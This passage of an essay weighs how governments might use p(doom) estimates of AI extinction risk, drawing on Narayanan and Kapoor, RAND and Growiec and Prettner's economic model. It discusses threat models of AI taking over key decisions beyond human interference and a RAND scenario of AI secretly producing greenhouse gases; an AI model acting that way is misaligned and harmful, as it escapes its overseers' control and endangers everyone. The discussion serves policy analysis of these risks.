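Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), gives pandemics as an example. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments didn't pay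 for it, and even after Covid they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because hardly anyone in the field models the collapse of large parts of the internet.

This approach fits their broader view, set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species. But it overlaps with what some people who are very worried about AI want. For *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues worked with people who wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario of runaway AI progress. According to a machine-written abstract, the two sides agreed that governments should keep AI from running critical systems on its own, require developers to be open about their work, arrange independent audits and prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored.

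The agreement does not extend to restrictions on AI development, which Narayanan and Kapoor call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a commenter on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the original essay, objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He adds that a good policy should work whether the risk is high or negligible. His objection is the most awkward one for Narayanan and Kapoor, because their case against restrictions depends on a judgement about the same unprecedented event.

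### What officials and audiences do with a number

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a cycle in which experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve the word for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. The public could learn Khan's mood from her figure, but it is hard to see which decision it could have guided.

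*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. Hubinger also gave 10%, but for a period half as long, a difference that an official who remembered only the percentage would miss. The best-known appeal to governments, the one-sentence statement of May 2023, avoided this problem by giving no number. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement's substance but admire its bluntness.

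A forecast can also leave people with no idea what to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, makes this complaint about Coxon's warning. Harford thinks many predictions were never meant to guide decisions. People make them for small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. Some make them for other reasons, such as to protect themselves. An astrologer who had reason to fear that Louis XI of France would execute him prophesied that he would die three days before the king, which gave the king a reason to keep him alive.

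Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He describes planners at a mainframe maker who forecast world demand for computing power. They might have got the total exactly right and still missed that customers would want it in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew p(doom) was 4% wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered pandemic, a military accident or a slow loss of control. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a way to start the serious conversations about AI or a way to avoid them. That probably depends on whether the number comes with reasoning that a minister can question, such as Carlsmith's six steps.

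Carissa Véliz, the Oxford philosopher, thinks the forecasts do harm. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may freeze, or give power to undeserving people who promise safety. She also points out that the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions, as in the 2008 financial crisis, and that executives with fortunes and bunkers may feel safer than they are. Her point about who carries the risk is in some tension with her objection to forecasts, because if a few executives are risking everyone's lives, the public has good reason to ask them what they think the odds are.

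Choosing extinction as the outcome to forecast can also distort policy. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, looked for ways that AI could kill everyone. RAND set aside nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people or more, because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone. It kept a scenario in which AI secretly makes huge amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. A government that ranked dangers by their chance of causing extinction could worry more about this scenario than about nuclear war.

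### Do AI companies profit from the fear?

Critics of p(doom) often ask who benefits from it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. She cites a database of over 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, says the effort to publicise Coxon's resignation looks coordinated.

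There is some evidence that warnings about future AI distract from present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor note that real attacks by swarms of AI agents in the summer of 2026 received far less coverage than Coxon's warning about what AI might do later. There is less evidence that companies invented the danger to sell their products. Coxon left before his shares vested, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, academics, who had no product to sell, gave a median probability of at least 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would gain from discrediting the warnings, think they are sincere but wrong. They attribute the surge of support for Coxon to a community that was already anxious and eager to talk to journalists.

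Company leaders who quote 10–25% and keep building AI are harder to interpret. They may not believe their own numbers, or they may believe that a rival would build the same thing if they stopped. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) acknowledges that the leaders who now back a slowdown may be acting in their own interest, but warns that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the probabilities to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory, but still argues that critics are too quick to dismiss the warnings as a scare tactic.

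A government could deal with the conflict of interest by ignoring estimates from anyone with a stake in an AI company. It would still have the academics' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it still wouldn't know how large the risk is.

### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use a probability still behaves as if it had one. Imagine a $100 billion programme that would halve the risk of extinction from AI. At AIRO's rate of $2.2 million per death, the loss of 8.2 billion people comes to about $18,000 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if

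p × 0.5 × $18,000 trillion > $100 billion,

which holds whenever p is above about 1 in 90,000. A finance minister who turns it down because all the forecasts are unreliable is acting as though the risk is lower than that, or as though the programme wouldn't work.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. If mathematicians could cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

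Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this reasoning. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. If extinction counts as a loss of all the people who might ever live, almost any probability makes preventing it everyone's top priority. Even without counting future people, the calculation above reaches the same conclusion at 1 in 50,000 as at 1 in 5, so the forecast hardly affects it. The conclusion depends mostly on the claim that the programme halves the risk, which nobody has measured. If the programme raised the risk instead, the same stakes would count against it.

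Governments act on judgement in other areas, for example when an intelligence agency estimates the chance of an invasion with no formula and few close precedents. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle, but disagree about AI extinction because they think it lacks comparisons even as good as those for a country leaving the euro. That had never happened either, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties.

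Two forecasts with the same probability can deserve different responses if one has better evidence behind it or if reasonable people disagree less about it. When the evidence is poor, governments have good reason to prefer cheap, reversible measures and to spend money on getting better evidence. Poor evidence doesn't justify treating a 5% probability as zero.

Governments can act even when experts disagree widely about the risk. The political writer Richard Hanania notes that in the 2024 AI Impacts survey a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, and he asks what a non-expert should do with such a range. One of his readers replies that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy of reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry,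 suggests that policymakers first work out how high the risk would have to be to justify a measure, and then ask only whether the risk is above that level.

### Forecasts that already count on governments

Another of Hanania's readers points out that some optimistic forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of strong regulation, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% with it and 5% without it. Her overall forecast is 1.4%, and a minister who dropped the regulation because that figure seemed low would raise the risk to 5%. The assumption is realistic, since LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 a major government will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

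A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI risk with asteroid risk. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid that approached, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk without any human response, but they can't fully separate AI risk from the response to it, because people build the systems and making them do what users want is part of making a good product. The reader concludes that probabilities are useless for AI policy. That seems too strong, because forecasters can estimate how likely AI development is to end well if a specific policy, such as a licensing law, passes and if it fails. Those estimates would also rest on judgement, but a legislature could use them when deciding whether to pass the law.

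### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner approach the problem from the other end in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask how much risk of extinction would be a fair price for an enormous economic boom. Their model starts with transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and splits p(doom) into four probabilities:

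- **p₁:** somebody builds transformative AI within the period.
- **p₂:** if so, AI takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- **p₃:** if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- **p₄:** if its goals are good at first, it can't correct them when circumstances change.

Either of the last two leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

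p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

One of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios uses 70%, 90%, 40% and 60%. Bad goals from the start contribute 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 25.2%, and good goals that later go wrong contribute 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22.7%, for a total of 47.9%. Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs to get a total near Hinton's 50%, but they stress that the inputs are their own and that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the experts for theirs.

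The four probabilities also determine the chance of the best outcome, in which AI takes over and serves humanity well indefinitely. The table shows this chance for three of the scenarios.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| AI is certain, but people probably stay in charge | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
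| AI is certain and probably takes over, but is very likely safe | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15.2% | 64.8% |

The p(doom) figures are within about four points of one another, but the chances of the best outcome differ by a factor of ten. A government that knew only p(doom) would know very little about what it might give up by stopping AI.

Growiec and Prettner then imagine a planner who cares only about human welfare and has two options. One is a world where people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. The other is an AI takeover that either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30% a year for good. With W as the total welfare each future would bring, the planner is indifferent when

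W(people in charge) = (1 − p) × W(AI boom), so p = 1 − W(people in charge) ÷ W(AI boom).

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner would reject transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe. Their planner discounts later welfare by 3% a year. In the central case, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%, far below most published estimates.

### What drives the threshold

That conclusion depends mainly on σ, the measure from the Ramsey rule of how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner use 1.5 in their central case. When σ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can pass. At 1.5 the formula is

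welfare = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ √C),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Welfare approaches 2 but never gets there, so the boom is worth little to people who are already close to the ceiling.

How close people are to the ceiling depends on how much they consume now relative to the survival minimum. The published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts them at 99.5% of the ceiling. On that assumption, someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. The table shows the thresholds recalculated for a more plausible starting point of 50 times the minimum, which is 86% of the ceiling when σ is 1.5.

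| σ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Starting from 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Changing the starting point raises the central threshold about thirtyfold, while changing the growth rate has a much smaller effect. In the published results at σ = 1.5, the acceptable risk is 0.11% if AI brings 5% growth and 0.30% if it brings 40%. The model also assumes that people must give up control to get the boom, because human decisions would hold the economy back. If they could keep control and still have 5% growth, the published threshold of 0.28% would fall to about 0.17%.

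Economists estimate σ from how people respond to ordinary risks and spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that these estimates may not describe how people feel about extinction. They also worry, as Véliz does, that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and chief executives with an unusually high tolerance for risk. On the published figures, a leader with a σ of 1 would accept a 45% chance of killing everyone, while a public with a σ of 1.5 would accept a 0.28% chance.

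Their argument for spending more on safety holds up better. With σ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the planner starts from 50 times the survival minimum, the figure is still about 75%. Growiec and Prettner contrast such results with the roughly $50 million the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. They assume, however, that the sacrifice would be certain to remove the risk, which no real research programme can guarantee.

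Forecasts of 2% and 17% can call for the same policy. Both are high enough to justify a lot of spending on safety. The decision to let AI take over depends on the highest risk a planner would accept. If that limit is 0.28%, both forecasts are too high, and if it is 45%, both are acceptable. If it is 8.8%, the planner would go ahead under the 2% forecast and refuse under the 17% forecast, so the government would need to know which one to believe.
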